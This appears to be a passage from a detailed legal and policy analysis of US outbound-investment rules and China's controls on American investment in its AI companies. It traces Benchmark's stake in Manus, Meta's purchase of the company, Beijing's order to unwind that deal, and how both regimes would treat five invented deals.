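Benchmark's lawyers also argued that Manus did not advance Chinese AI, because it trained no models. There was some evidence against this. Ji Yichao, Manus's co-founder and chief scientist, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and Semafor pointed out that many recent gains in AI had come from running models longer rather than training them. The rule in force classifies a system by its purpose and training compute. A company could advance the field without meeting either test, which is a reason to want a wider rule.

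The argument about location was weaker. Manus had staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data on Western-run servers outside China. But the rule doesn't consider where a company keeps its data, and a Cayman parent can still count as Chinese if, for instance, a Chinese developer accounts for more than half of its spending. Manus still had offices in Beijing and Wuhan that spring. If most of its engineers worked there, their pay might have pushed the Chinese share of spending above half.

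The Treasury has not announced a result. Its first penalty under the rule was the Amidi fine of July 2026, so it had not fined Benchmark before then. Benchmark may still have been within the 30-day reporting period when the Treasury wrote to it. If the deal was notifiable and Benchmark never reported it, the Treasury could fine the firm up to twice the value of its investment, which would be $150 million if Benchmark supplied the whole round.

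The Treasury began its inquiry before Manus moved to Singapore in June or July. The rule's tests apply as of the day of the deal, so a later move should not have changed whether the deal was covered. Rhodium Group, however, writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus had relocated.

### The move to Singapore and the sale to Meta

In the summer of 2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. It laid off employees in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

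Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, writes that the move let the company get around both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. The American rules encourage such moves, according to *The Manus Decision* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. In its account, pension funds and other institutions come under scrutiny for their exposure to China and pass the pressure on to venture managers, who then ask Chinese-founded companies to relocate key staff, close their mainland operations and stop serving Chinese users. Each step reduces the risk under US rules, but to Chinese officials it can look like a coordinated removal of technology. It is not public whether Benchmark asked Manus to do any of this.

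On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would continue to operate from Singapore. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI* by Davis Polk, Meta's law firm. Press estimates of the price ranged from just over $2 billion to about $2.5 billion, roughly 20 to 25 times Manus's annual recurring revenue, which had recently passed $100 million.

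A Meta spokesperson promised that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" in Manus and that it would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune's *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'* (2025). Both promises fit the US rule's exception for complete buyouts of Chinese owners, but neither addressed the concerns of Chinese officials who were worried about technology leaving the country.

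### The Chinese inquiry and the one-sentence order

MOFCOM announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the purchase with other departments. They would review it under the laws on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The *Financial Times* had reported that officials were asking whether Manus needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. If it did, the move itself could have been a violation, regardless of who later bought the company.

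The *Financial Times* reported in March that two Manus co-founders were under a travel ban, but the restriction may have been less formal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. According to Chambers, MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the situation.

On 27 April, the NDRC's security review office issued a decision to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, in the English wording of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). This was the first time that China had used the 2021 measures to undo a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final, so Meta could not appeal to a court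 or a higher agency.

The decision was a single sentence. The NDRC did not name Meta or describe a threat to national security. It did not explain how the purchase of a Singapore company was an investment in China, or say which companies, people and technology made up the "project".

The Chinese government's only stated ground for prohibiting the acquisition was that it had acted in accordance with laws and regulations. In May, its spokesperson added only the general principle that foreign investment should not harm China's security or interests. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, put the decision in the context of international competition in AI. Such commentary can indicate how officials think, but it has no legal force.

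The law the NDRC chose helps to explain why it gave no reasons. China's export catalogue had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models, and export controls do not let officials reverse a sale, as Morgan Lewis explains. Merger control would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision, according to O'Melveny. The security review required neither and allowed the NDRC to undo the purchase.

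Lawyers have tried to supply the missing reasons. Zhou suggests that officials feared losing AI technology, skilled staff and data linked to China, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules. The word "project" and MOFCOM's early interest in the move support the point about evasion. The concern about data is harder to assess because Manus stored its data outside China and much of it may have come from foreign users. Chambers adds an industrial policy motive, which is to deter teams from building a product with Chinese engineers and infrastructure and then selling it to an American company.

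Meta said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It did not specify which country's law it meant. If the Chinese measures cover a company that has moved to Singapore, Meta should probably have filed under them before closing; otherwise, it had no duty to file.

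### How Meta gave the company back

Trivium China questioned whether Beijing could enforce an order against two companies outside China. Morgan Lewis considered enforcement a credible risk and listed the usual sources of pressure, including the buyer's business interests in China, the founders' family ties and any remaining staff or customers there. Meta complied, so the order's enforceability was never tested.

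The separation began at the start of June, when Manus staff lost access to Meta's internal data systems and Meta employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. Meta told its staff in a memo to move existing projects to its own tools because it was "sunsetting" Manus, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

Manus's founders first tried to raise about $1 billion to buy the company back from Meta. By 19 June several early backers were planning to pay $2 billion for it, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which cites The Information. They included Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and two Chinese venture investors, ZhenFund and HSG (the former Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital). These investors had reportedly sold their stakes when Meta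 bought the company. In July Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to Li's *Tencent seeks control of Manus* (2026).

The best evidence that the sale took place is Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). A person close to Manus told Caixin in August that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other former main shareholders had bought the shares from Meta for $2 billion.

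If the reported figures are right, Meta recovered roughly its purchase price but gave up a much larger business than it had bought. The Information reported in June that Manus's annualised revenue had reached about $500 million, five times its level at the time of the acquisition. A price of $2 billion was 20 times annualised revenue when Meta bought the company and four times when Meta sold it.

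The order required the parties to restore the earlier situation, but Manus's ownership may not be the same as before. Caixin does not name Benchmark among the buyers, although its "other shareholders" could include the firm. If Benchmark did buy shares back, that would be a new investment under the US rule, and the firm would again have had to decide whether Manus was Chinese. Its earlier legal advice would not have settled the question, because the owners, staff and product had all changed since.

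Customers learned of the separation on 11 August. In Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), the company announced that it would delete data that certain users had generated since Meta's acquisition. Users had until the morning of 23 August to save copies, and they could upload them again from 25 August. Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) explains what would happen to affected accounts:

- Accounts created before the acquisition would survive, but their tasks from after 29 December would be deleted.
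- Accounts created or altered since then would disappear entirely unless their owners restored them from a backup.
- Manus would cancel subscriptions started since the acquisition and refund part of the price.

The company attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" without naming them, so it is unclear whether the NDRC demanded the deletion or Manus was complying with privacy law elsewhere.

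Some effects of the merger are hard to reverse. Even if the shares change hands again and files are deleted, Meta's engineers will still know what they learned about the agent while the two teams worked together. Chambers doubts that anyone can cleanly return an AI business to its state before a merger.

By early September the founding team was running Manus as an independent company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). On 8 October its parent announced a new funding round of more than $500 million. (The figure in the headline of AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) is in Singapore dollars.) Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested.

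The companies have confirmed most of the sequence but few of the prices:

| Event | Confirmed | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 round | $75 million raised; a Benchmark partner on the board | Valuation of about $500 million |
| Meta's purchase | Announced on 29 December 2025 and completed | Price of $2 billion to $2.5 billion |
| Chinese inquiry | MOFCOM's assessment; the NDRC's order of 27 April 2026 | Travel restrictions on two executives |
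| Separation | Data deletion; return to independence | Buyback for $2 billion, and who the buyers were |
| October 2026 round | More than $500 million, and the main investors | A target valuation of $4 billion |
| Plans | None announced | A joint venture incorporated in China; no Hong Kong listing process before 2027 |

The target valuation, twice what Meta reportedly paid, comes from China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026).

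### What makes a company Chinese

The US rule sets out legal tests for this, but China has published no equivalent for companies that have moved abroad. Lawyers have had to infer Beijing's approach from one sentence and the facts of the case. Morgan Lewis concludes that the NDRC looked at where Manus developed its technology, where its engineers gained their expertise and how the intellectual property left the original Chinese company.

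| Connection to China | US rule in force | Beijing's apparent approach |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A Chinese registration is enough, but an offshore one does not clear a company | An offshore registration carries little weight |
| Founders | They matter through their shares, votes and board seats | Their origins and remaining ties probably matter |
| Staff | Their location helps to show the main place of business and where the company spends its money | Where they gained their expertise matters as well as where they work now |
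| Technology | Where the company developed it is not a separate test | Where the company developed it probably matters most |

The US tests apply to a company as it is on the day of the investment, while the Chinese government seems to consider its history. If Manus moved its managers, dismissed its mainland staff and replaced its shareholders, it would at some point stop being Chinese under the US rule, but the Chinese government might still consider it Chinese because engineers in Beijing had built the first version.

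The reverse can also happen. Suppose two Chinese citizens leave their jobs in Beijing, register a company in Singapore and develop their first product there. As long as they own at least half of the shares, the company has the tie to China that the US rule requires. Beijing would have a weaker claim to technology developed outside China, although officials could argue that the founders brought their expertise with them. Chambers concedes that it is hard to know in advance how much connection to China is enough.

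Morgan Lewis warns that each government's claim may strengthen the other's. If Beijing can reverse the sale of a relocated company, the US Treasury might reason that the company is still under Chinese authority. This argument has limited force under the current rule, which has no test for whether a foreign regulator claims jurisdiction. It would have more force under the October 2026 proposal, which includes a test for whether a Chinese person or government body can direct a company's management. Even so, a government that can block a company's sale does not necessarily control its management. The US government, for example, does not run American companies just because CFIUS can stop foreigners from buying them.

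The United States has also disregarded a company's offshore registration. ByteDance's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but Congress treated TikTok as subject to Chinese control and forced a sale of TikTok's American business. Unlike Manus and Meta, ByteDance could read the government's reasons and challenge them in court. It lost at the Supreme Court in January 2025.

Under a test based on a company's history, moving abroad after the product succeeds may be too late, so it is safer for founders to start the company outside China. Trivium China warns that Beijing could drive away the entrepreneurs it wants to keep. But it adds that if officials had let the Manus sale stand, more strategically important companies such as DeepSeek might have tried the same thing.

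## Where the two regimes match and where they differ

On the day of Bloomberg's report in April, The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* called China's approval requirement "the inbound mirror" of the US rule. Others have since made the same comparison. The table compares how the two regimes apply to private investments in Chinese AI companies.

| | US rule in force | US proposal | China's April 2026 requirement |
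|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The American investor | The American investor | The Chinese company |
| Legal form | Regulation | Draft regulation under a statute | Unpublished instruction |
| Default answer | Yes, yes with a report, or no, depending on the AI system | No | No, unless the government approves |
| Technologies | AI, semiconductors, quantum | The same, plus biotechnology, supercomputing and hypersonics | No public list; the companies named develop AI |
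| Nationality | American money going to China | American money going to China and four other countries | American money only |
| Reach abroad | Americans' foreign subsidiaries; Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Also companies that a Chinese person directs by other means | Unknown |
| Penalty | Fines, forced sales, prison for wilful violations | Fines and forced sales | None published |
| Publication and appeal | Public text and reasons; investors can go to court | Public draft, open to comment; courts probably as now | No public text; no known appeal |

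The regimes mirror each other in that the US rule binds the buyer of the shares and the Chinese requirement binds the seller, but they differ on most other points. The Next Web is slightly wrong to describe the US rule as a ban on certain investments made without Treasury "approval or notification", because the rule has no approval step.

The October proposal would bring the two regimes closer. An American fund could no longer invest in a smaller Chinese AI developer and notify the Treasury afterwards. Both governments would then bar such investments by default, so the claim that the regimes mirror each other would be more accurate in 2027 than it was in April 2026.

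The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* later identified a different Chinese counterpart to the US rule, China's regulations on its own companies' investments abroad. Those regulations belong to the same legal category as the US rule because each governs what a country's own investors do overseas. But one purpose of the Chinese regulations is to stop technology and engineers from leaving, which the United States mostly does through export controls.

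### Who gains from an American stake

American officials want to stop this investment because they think it helps Chinese companies too much. The 2023 executive order behind the current rule lists benefits that can come with American money, including management help, introductions to skilled staff, and a higher standing that makes it easier to raise more money. For example, having a famous Californian backer may help a start-up hire engineers and attract other investors.

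Another worry was a loophole in the export controls, which the economist Martin Chorzempa described in ChinaTalk's *Outbound Investment Controls*, recorded two days after Biden signed the order. An American company could not send China its most advanced chips or the software to design them, but an American fund could invest in a Chinese company that was trying to develop its own. If that company succeeded, China would no longer need the American products, and the export controls would become ineffective.

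Beijing reportedly aims to keep American investors from taking stakes in sensitive sectors. Bloomberg also reports that many Chinese academics had lamented the loss of Manus to the United States and worried that other start-ups would follow. The concern here is that the American side gains too much.

If a California fund offers $30 million for 10 per cent of a start-up in Hangzhou, officials in Washington may object because the deal would benefit the start-up, while officials in Beijing may object because it would benefit the fund.

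The two governments can't both have reason to object to the same investment if each cares only about the gap between the two countries. Suppose an American fund's money, advice and contacts would add 5 units (an arbitrary measure) to a Chinese start-up's strength, and the stake would give the American side knowledge worth 3. China gains 2 more than the United States, so only Washington has reason to object. Now suppose a Chinese fund would otherwise put up the same money, which accounts for 4 of the 5 units. American participation then adds only 1 unit to the start-up and still gives the Americans 3, so the United States gains 2 more than China and only Beijing has reason to object.

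The answer therefore depends heavily on how easily Chinese AI companies can replace American investors. The easier this is, the less Beijing gives up by refusing American investment and the less Washington achieves by restricting it.

Both objections can be sound if the governments are worried about different things. American officials might see danger in any improvement to a model the Chinese army could use, whatever Americans learn in exchange. Chinese officials might see the same danger in any loss of control over an important company, however much money the investment brings in.

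The gains can also come at different times. Benchmark invested in Manus while the company still had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and Meta bought it months later. An American official could reasonably have worried about the first deal and a Chinese official about the second.

The two governments may both block a small venture investment, but their aims differ, so they want opposite outcomes when an American company tries to buy the whole business. The US rule's exception for complete buyouts makes sense because they take the technology out of Chinese hands, which is the worst case for Chinese officials.

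Either aim less easily explains controls on a passive 2 per cent stake, since such a shareholder gives little advice and sees few secrets. Chinese officials may have another reason to dislike American shareholders, however small. Morgan Lewis describes contracts that oblige a company to buy back an investor's shares if a regulator takes action against it. The firm says these clauses encourage companies to restructure aggressively to stay clear of US rules, in addition to investors' direct demands that they move staff abroad. If that is right, the American rules helped cause the departures that Beijing is trying to prevent.

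### The case for retaliation

The approval requirement singles out American money, which is the best reason to see it as retaliation. If officials objected to foreign shareholders in general, they could have told Moonshot to refuse Emirati and Singaporean money too.

It also came while Beijing was preparing for economic conflict. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the White House said that China would stop retaliating against American companies. Chu (2026), in *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit*, reported for Reuters that Beijing had instead moved quickly to expand its means of applying pressure. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in a policy brief (FDD, 2026) that the later regulations on Chinese investment abroad give Beijing "nominal legal cover" to increase economic pressure on the United States.

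The order of events does not strongly suggest that the instruction was a response to US policy. Regulators had been instructing companies for weeks before Bloomberg's report, so they can hardly have been responding to the White House announcement that The Next Web linked to the instruction. That announcement, of a crackdown on Chinese developers who train their models on the output of American ones, came only two days before the report. The US investment rule had been in force for almost 16 months. Bloomberg's sources traced the instruction to the Manus deal.

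Another difficulty is that a punishment deters only if the other side knows about it, and the NDRC denied the reports instead of advertising the measure. China could still have traded it away in negotiations. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* mentions reports that the two countries were negotiating over investment and had promised to set up a joint "investment board". An unpublished restriction is easy to drop in such talks, but there is no public evidence that Chinese officials offered to drop this one.

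### The case for defence

The people who described the instruction to Bloomberg presented it as a defensive measure, and several other Chinese measures from 2026 support that account. Semafor's *China tightens controls on outbound investment* cites reports that Beijing was restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, much as it does for nuclear scientists. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* described meetings where officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai discussed new limits on exports and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Both the travel restrictions and the export limits could keep knowledge in China, but they would do little to punish American investors.

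Chinese lawyers defend the Manus decision on similar grounds. In *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition*, Peng, Shen and Sun (2026) treat the company's move to Singapore and its sale to Meta as parts of one arrangement. They argue that regulators may look at the arrangement as a whole and ask whether key technology is leaving China. The article appeared in Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, so it is better evidence of how the government wants people to see the decision than of how officials reached it.

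This reading does not easily explain the controls on small stakes. Manus moved its engineers and technology abroad and then sold everything, whereas a fund that buys 2 per cent of StepFun moves nothing out of Shanghai. Technology could also leak through a Gulf investor, whom the instruction reportedly does not cover. And Moonshot has released the parameters of many of its Kimi models for anyone to download, so it is odd to worry about what a minor shareholder might see.

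Concern about losing technology could partly explain why China focuses on American investors, even if it has no wish to retaliate. Published parameters do not reveal how a company trained its model, and the people who know can leave. An early American investor may later push for a sale to an American buyer. The United States is also China's closest competitor in AI, so Chinese officials with this concern might well start with American investors.

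### The case for convergence

A third explanation is that both governments now see AI as a national asset that private owners should not be free to sell. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting on the July meetings, makes this comparison directly. Morgan Lewis sees the Manus decision as part of an international trend towards reciprocity in screening technology investments.

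The European Union has also urged its members to review investments abroad in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, according to The New York Times' *China Builds an Economic Fortress as Global Tensions Rise*. Retaliation does not explain European officials' interest, because there was no American ban on European investors for them to answer. Support for reviewing such investments therefore seems to extend beyond the dispute between Washington and Beijing.

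This was a real change for China. Bloomberg points out that Beijing had for years encouraged its most ambitious companies to look for partners abroad, including American financiers. But *No more middle ground* (Tao, 2026) traces China's security review of foreign buyers back to the mid-2000s, well before any American outbound programme, so China did not take the idea from the US outbound rule.

The main objection to the convergence explanation is that the two governments mean different things by "national security". The New York Times finds that Beijing defines it far more broadly than the United States or Europe and writes correspondingly wider rules. The Treasury's proposal narrows that difference for AI, since it would treat every Chinese AI developer as a security concern. Convergence can also explain why Beijing wants to control foreign investment in AI, but not why its instruction is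 secret and limited to Americans.

Defence explains more of the evidence than any other motive. It fits Manus as the trigger, the sources' account and the other measures, and it is compatible with the focus on Americans. Retaliation may still have influenced the timing or made the policy easier to adopt. How officials handle requests would be better evidence than anything now public. If they approve passive American stakes but refuse those with board seats or technical access, they are probably worried about technology. If they nearly stop approving requests each time Washington announces a new restriction, retaliation is more likely. Extending the policy to all foreign investors would suggest a general policy of economic security.

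### CFIUS as the closer counterpart

Zhou considers China's security review broadly comparable to CFIUS, the older American system for reviewing foreign investment in US companies. In both systems, officials have wide discretion to clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and they look beyond its formal structure to the technology involved and the foreign investor's influence.

Both regimes can also undo deals that have already closed. The Chinese games company Kunlun finished buying the American dating app Grindr in 2018 and sold it in 2020 under pressure from CFIUS. Meta similarly returned Manus after buying it, under pressure from China.

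The April requirement resembles CFIUS less than the security review does. Suppose a Hangzhou fund wants to buy 10 per cent of an AI start-up in California. If the fund would get a board seat or access to unpublished technical information, CFIUS can review the deal and the president can block it. If it would get neither, and no say in the start-up's important decisions, CFIUS generally has no power over the purchase. An American fund making the same passive investment in a Hangzhou start-up would need the Chinese government's approval if the start-up had received the instruction.

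The default also differs. A foreigner may buy into an American company unless the US government intervenes, although some deals require a filing first. Under the April requirement, the Chinese company must refuse the investment unless its government has agreed to it.

The two regimes treat investors' nationality more similarly than the American statute suggests. CFIUS can review investors from any country, but the America First Investment Policy of February 2025 directs officials to use it to restrict investors tied to China in strategic sectors, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The same policy encourages investment from allies, so it favours British investors over Chinese ones, much as a Chinese instruction stops American investors but leaves Emirati ones alone.

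Geopolitechs describes the American system as more formal, with clearer rules and precedents, and the Chinese one as more flexible and less transparent. A commenter on the article who claimed to have seen CFIUS up close many times replied that it was "not at all transparent". Both descriptions are fair, because CFIUS publishes its regulations and annual statistics but handles individual cases in confidence.

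US courts give foreign buyers limited help. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Federal law does not let courts review the president's decision itself, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. In China, Meta received one sentence about Manus and could not appeal, and a company that gets a private instruction may receive nothing in writing.

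China has also used its formal review far less often, at least in public. CFIUS handles hundreds of filings a year, while Tao names only a few known Chinese cases before Manus, including the American firm Carlyle's bid for the machinery maker XCMG in 2005. The number of formal decisions understates how much the Chinese system affects deals, though, because companies often consult regulators early and then change or abandon their plans. According to Geopolitechs, the review has most of its effect through this self-restraint. The April instruction would work in much the same way, since a founder can decline an American offer without any formal decision being made.

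### The Chinese protest of October 2026

MOFCOM objected to the Treasury's proposal on 24 October, two days after the Treasury published it. A spokesperson expressed "grave concern" and "firm opposition", according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026). The ministry called the proposal discriminatory and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. It also said the rules would disrupt normal business between companies, break with what the two presidents had agreed and hurt American firms. It reserved the right to take "corresponding measures".

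If the reports about the April instruction are accurate, the first charge, discrimination, applies to China as well. The Treasury's proposal covers investment going to China and a handful of other countries, while the Chinese requirement covers only investment coming from the United States. The ministry could reply that a Chinese company can at least ask for permission, but that defence is weak while the conditions for approval are secret.

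The complaint about national security is stronger. A ban that could cover a clothing retailer with a small recommendation model is hard to justify by the risk to the American military. But China is badly placed to complain, because its own security review measures do not define national security and the NDRC named no threat when it prohibited the Manus deal.

The ministry is partly right that American companies would suffer, and some of them agree. China Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026) quotes John Crowley, head of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, as saying "We cannot restrict our way to success". The state newspaper also cites a 7.7 per cent rise in American investment in China in the first nine months of 2026 as a sign of enthusiasm. That figure covers American companies' investment in general, so it is little evidence of trends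 in venture funding for AI.

Beijing reportedly tells its own companies to refuse American investment but protests against a US ban on the same deals, possibly because it wants to make the choice itself. Under the April requirement, Chinese officials can admit a useful American investor and turn away a worrying one, while a US ban would block both. The proposed US ban also covers biotechnology and much of the chip industry, where no one has reported a Chinese instruction to refuse American money.

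Treasury Secretary Bessent wants to stop rivals from using American investment to develop critical technologies. The April instruction serves that goal by keeping American money out of Moonshot and StepFun, at no cost to the Treasury. The Treasury did not immediately respond when Sultan and Lamba asked about the instruction in April. American officials also could not easily object in principle to a check on foreign buyers, because they use CFIUS against Chinese ones. They would have a better case against the instruction's secrecy and the lack of any appeal.

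The ministry did not specify its "corresponding measures". Dechert notes that China already has a list it can use to restrict or bar investment by particular foreigners, and it could add American funds to that list. But refusing American money would do the United States little harm in AI once the Treasury had forbidden Americans to invest in private Chinese AI companies. To put real pressure on Washington, Beijing would have to restrict something American companies still want from China, such as access to its consumer market or its rare earth minerals.

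## Five kinds of deal taken through both sets of rules

Investors have few official decisions to go by. Washington has announced one fine under its rule, against Amidi, and Beijing has published one order against a foreign purchase of an AI company, Manus. This section applies the US rule in force, the October 2026 proposal as drafted, and the Chinese controls to five invented deals. The Chinese controls include both the published laws and the unpublished April 2026 approval requirement.

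### A 3 per cent stake in a Beijing developer

A California venture fund offers $30 million for 3 per cent of a private company in Beijing, valuing it at $1 billion after the investment. The company's largest model is the 70-billion-parameter one from the earlier calculation, trained with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Customers use the model for office work. The fund would receive annual accounts but no board seat.

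Under the US rule in force, the fund may buy the shares but must report the purchase within 30 days. The main uncertainty is the compute estimate. The rule would ban the deal only if the true figure were more than about 2.4 times the estimate, which could happen if the developer left out later stages of training or distilled the model from a larger one.

The proposal would ban the purchase if it cost more than $50,000, however small the stake. A fund that had already bought its 3 per cent could keep it but could not buy more shares in the next private round to maintain that percentage. If the new shares made up 10 per cent of the enlarged total, the fund's stake would shrink to 2.7 per cent.

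A fund that lends through a convertible note has a worse problem. Like the present rule, the COINS Act counts the conversion of a note into shares as a separate transaction, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026). A fund could lawfully buy a note in January 2027 and be barred from converting it a few months later. Unless the final rule protects older notes, the fund would be an ordinary lender to a company that may have no profits from which to repay the loan.

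China's published laws probably don't restrict this purchase, because the fund gains no influence over the company and sees none of its technology. The April requirement matters more. If regulators have instructed the company to comply with it, the company must refuse the money unless the government approves. If they haven't, no public rule clearly stops the company from accepting, though it may prefer to ask first.

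### An endowment behind a Hong Kong fund

Suppose a Hong Kong fund buys the same 3 per cent. An American university endowment has committed $20 million of the fund's $200 million as a limited partner. No American manages or controls the fund, so the US rule does not bind it.

The rule can still apply to the endowment. If the endowment knew when it committed the money that the fund was likely to make investments of this kind, it would have to report the purchase. If training the model had taken more than 10²⁵ operations, the endowment would have broken a ban, even though it did not choose the purchase.

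The endowment can avoid this if its commitment is no more than $2 million or if it has a binding promise about how its money will be used. The $2 million limit applies to the total across a fund's co-investment vehicles, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. An endowment with $1.5 million in the main fund and $1 million in a side vehicle is therefore over the limit. This endowment has committed $20 million, so it needs the promise. The other partners would then have to supply the $3 million that would have been its share of the $30 million purchase.

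The COINS Act may make that promise much harder to give. The fund now has to promise only that it will not use the endowment's money for prohibited or notifiable deals. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026) explains that under the Act the promise would have to rule out every "covered national security transaction", a term that includes investments in Chinese companies with no connection to sensitive technology. If the term is read literally, the fund could not use the endowment's money to invest in a Chinese bakery chain, and a fund that invests only in China could not invest that money at all.

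Sidley could not tell whether Congress intended this or made a drafting error, and suggested that the Treasury could address it in the regulations. If the final rule keeps the promise limited to sensitive technologies, the endowment could stay in the fund without taking part in its AI deals.

The result under China's rules depends on how officials define American capital. If they trace the money to its source, a tenth of it is American. Keeping the endowment's money out of the purchase would remove that tenth, so the same promise could satisfy both governments if the fund has no other American partners.

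### More shares in a large platform

A New York fund owns 1 per cent of a private internet platform in Beijing. The platform is worth $100 billion and trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations. Another American investor offers to sell the fund a further 0.5 per cent for $500 million.

The rule in force bans the purchase. The fund's existing shares give it no right to buy more, even if it bought them years before the rule took effect. The sale would bring the platform no new money and leave total American ownership unchanged, but neither fact exempts it. The maximum civil penalty would be $1 billion, twice the value of the purchase.

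The proposal would ban it too, whatever compute the platform had used. The result would be less certain if managers in Singapore ran the platform's parent company. The present rule could still cover that parent through its revenue and spending test, which Skadden notes the COINS Act omits. The Treasury's draft would probably cover the parent anyway if a founder in Beijing directed its management, or if most of its business took place in China.

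The closest Chinese precedent is the reported decision that ByteDance should not consent to secondary sales to US investors without government approval. Nobody has reported a similar decision about other platforms. If one applied to this deal, both governments would impede it.

The New York fund's percentage stake could still rise without a purchase. If the platform bought back 5 per cent of its shares from other holders and cancelled them, the fund's 1 per cent would become about 1.05 per cent. Neither set of rules obviously covers this, since the fund acquires nothing. The fund could also sell its shares, but it might get a lower price without American bidders.

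### A start-up that moved to Singapore

A software company in Texas agrees to pay $500 million for a start-up that makes an AI agent. The start-up built the first version in Shanghai, then moved its headquarters and 40 engineers to Singapore, leaving 12 in a Shanghai subsidiary. Its Chinese founders own 40 per cent, and American and Singaporean funds own the rest.

The US rule in force may not treat the parent as Chinese, because its headquarters are outside China and Chinese owners hold less than half of it. But the Shanghai subsidiary is Chinese, and the Texas company would acquire it too. If the subsidiary does work that the rule lists, the Texas company would have to report the deal or, for the most sensitive systems, abandon it.

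The exception for complete buyouts would help with the founders' shares but not with the Shanghai office. According to Cleary Gottlieb's summary of the Act's version, the exception covers businesses or assets outside the countries of concern, and the American buyer must acquire the Chinese side's entire interest in them, so the founders could not keep 5 per cent of the start-up as an incentive to stay. The Texas company would probably be safe under both the current rule and the proposal if the start-up closed the Shanghai office before the company bought all the founders' shares.

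Chinese officials may see closing that office as another step in moving the technology out of China. Zhou warns that such steps do not reliably put a company beyond Chinese review if its technology, data, staff or operations keep a material connection to China, and this start-up's technology keeps one even after the office closes.

The Texas company would gain full control, so if the Chinese measures apply, it should file before completing the purchase. The review could take several months, and by filing, the parties would concede that Beijing has authority over a Singapore company. If they don't file, officials could order them to undo the deal at any later date. Clearance would not resolve every legal question, since export controls, merger control, data rules and cybersecurity review may each apply separately, as Zhou points out.

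The risk is hard to judge from one published order. Zhou expects it to be greatest when the buyer is a major American company, the technology is highly sensitive, or the earlier restructuring looks like evasion. A medium-sized buyer from Texas might attract less attention than Meta did, but it would be unwise to rely on that with $500 million at stake.

### A Hong Kong listing

An asset manager in Boston signs an agreement to buy $50 million of shares in the Hong Kong offering of a Chinese developer whose main model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A month after the listing, it buys another $20 million of shares on the exchange.

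The US rule in force exempts the later purchase, as long as the shares carry only the usual rights of a small shareholder. Sidley (2026) explains that it also exempts the purchase in the offering if settlement comes after the listing. If the shares reached the manager at 8 a.m. and the listing took effect at 9.30, the exception might not apply, so the manager should check the exact order of events on the day. If the manager had bought the same company's shares privately three months earlier, the purchase would have been illegal.

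Later fundraising by the listed company is also mostly open to Americans. The manager may buy newly issued shares if they are the same class as the traded shares and interchangeable with them. It may also buy bonds that convert only into traded shares, but McDermott Will & Schulte notes that the manager would have to check the conversion separately.

The proposal would continue to exempt stock purchases, according to the Associated Press. The Act's exception no longer requires the buyer to have only standard minority rights, though Sidley thinks the Treasury may restore that condition. Another part of the Act could still stop the manager. Cleary Gottlieb explains that it allows the president to bar Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in Chinese companies that knowingly have significant operations in the defence or surveillance sectors. The manager would need to check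 sanctions lists before each purchase.

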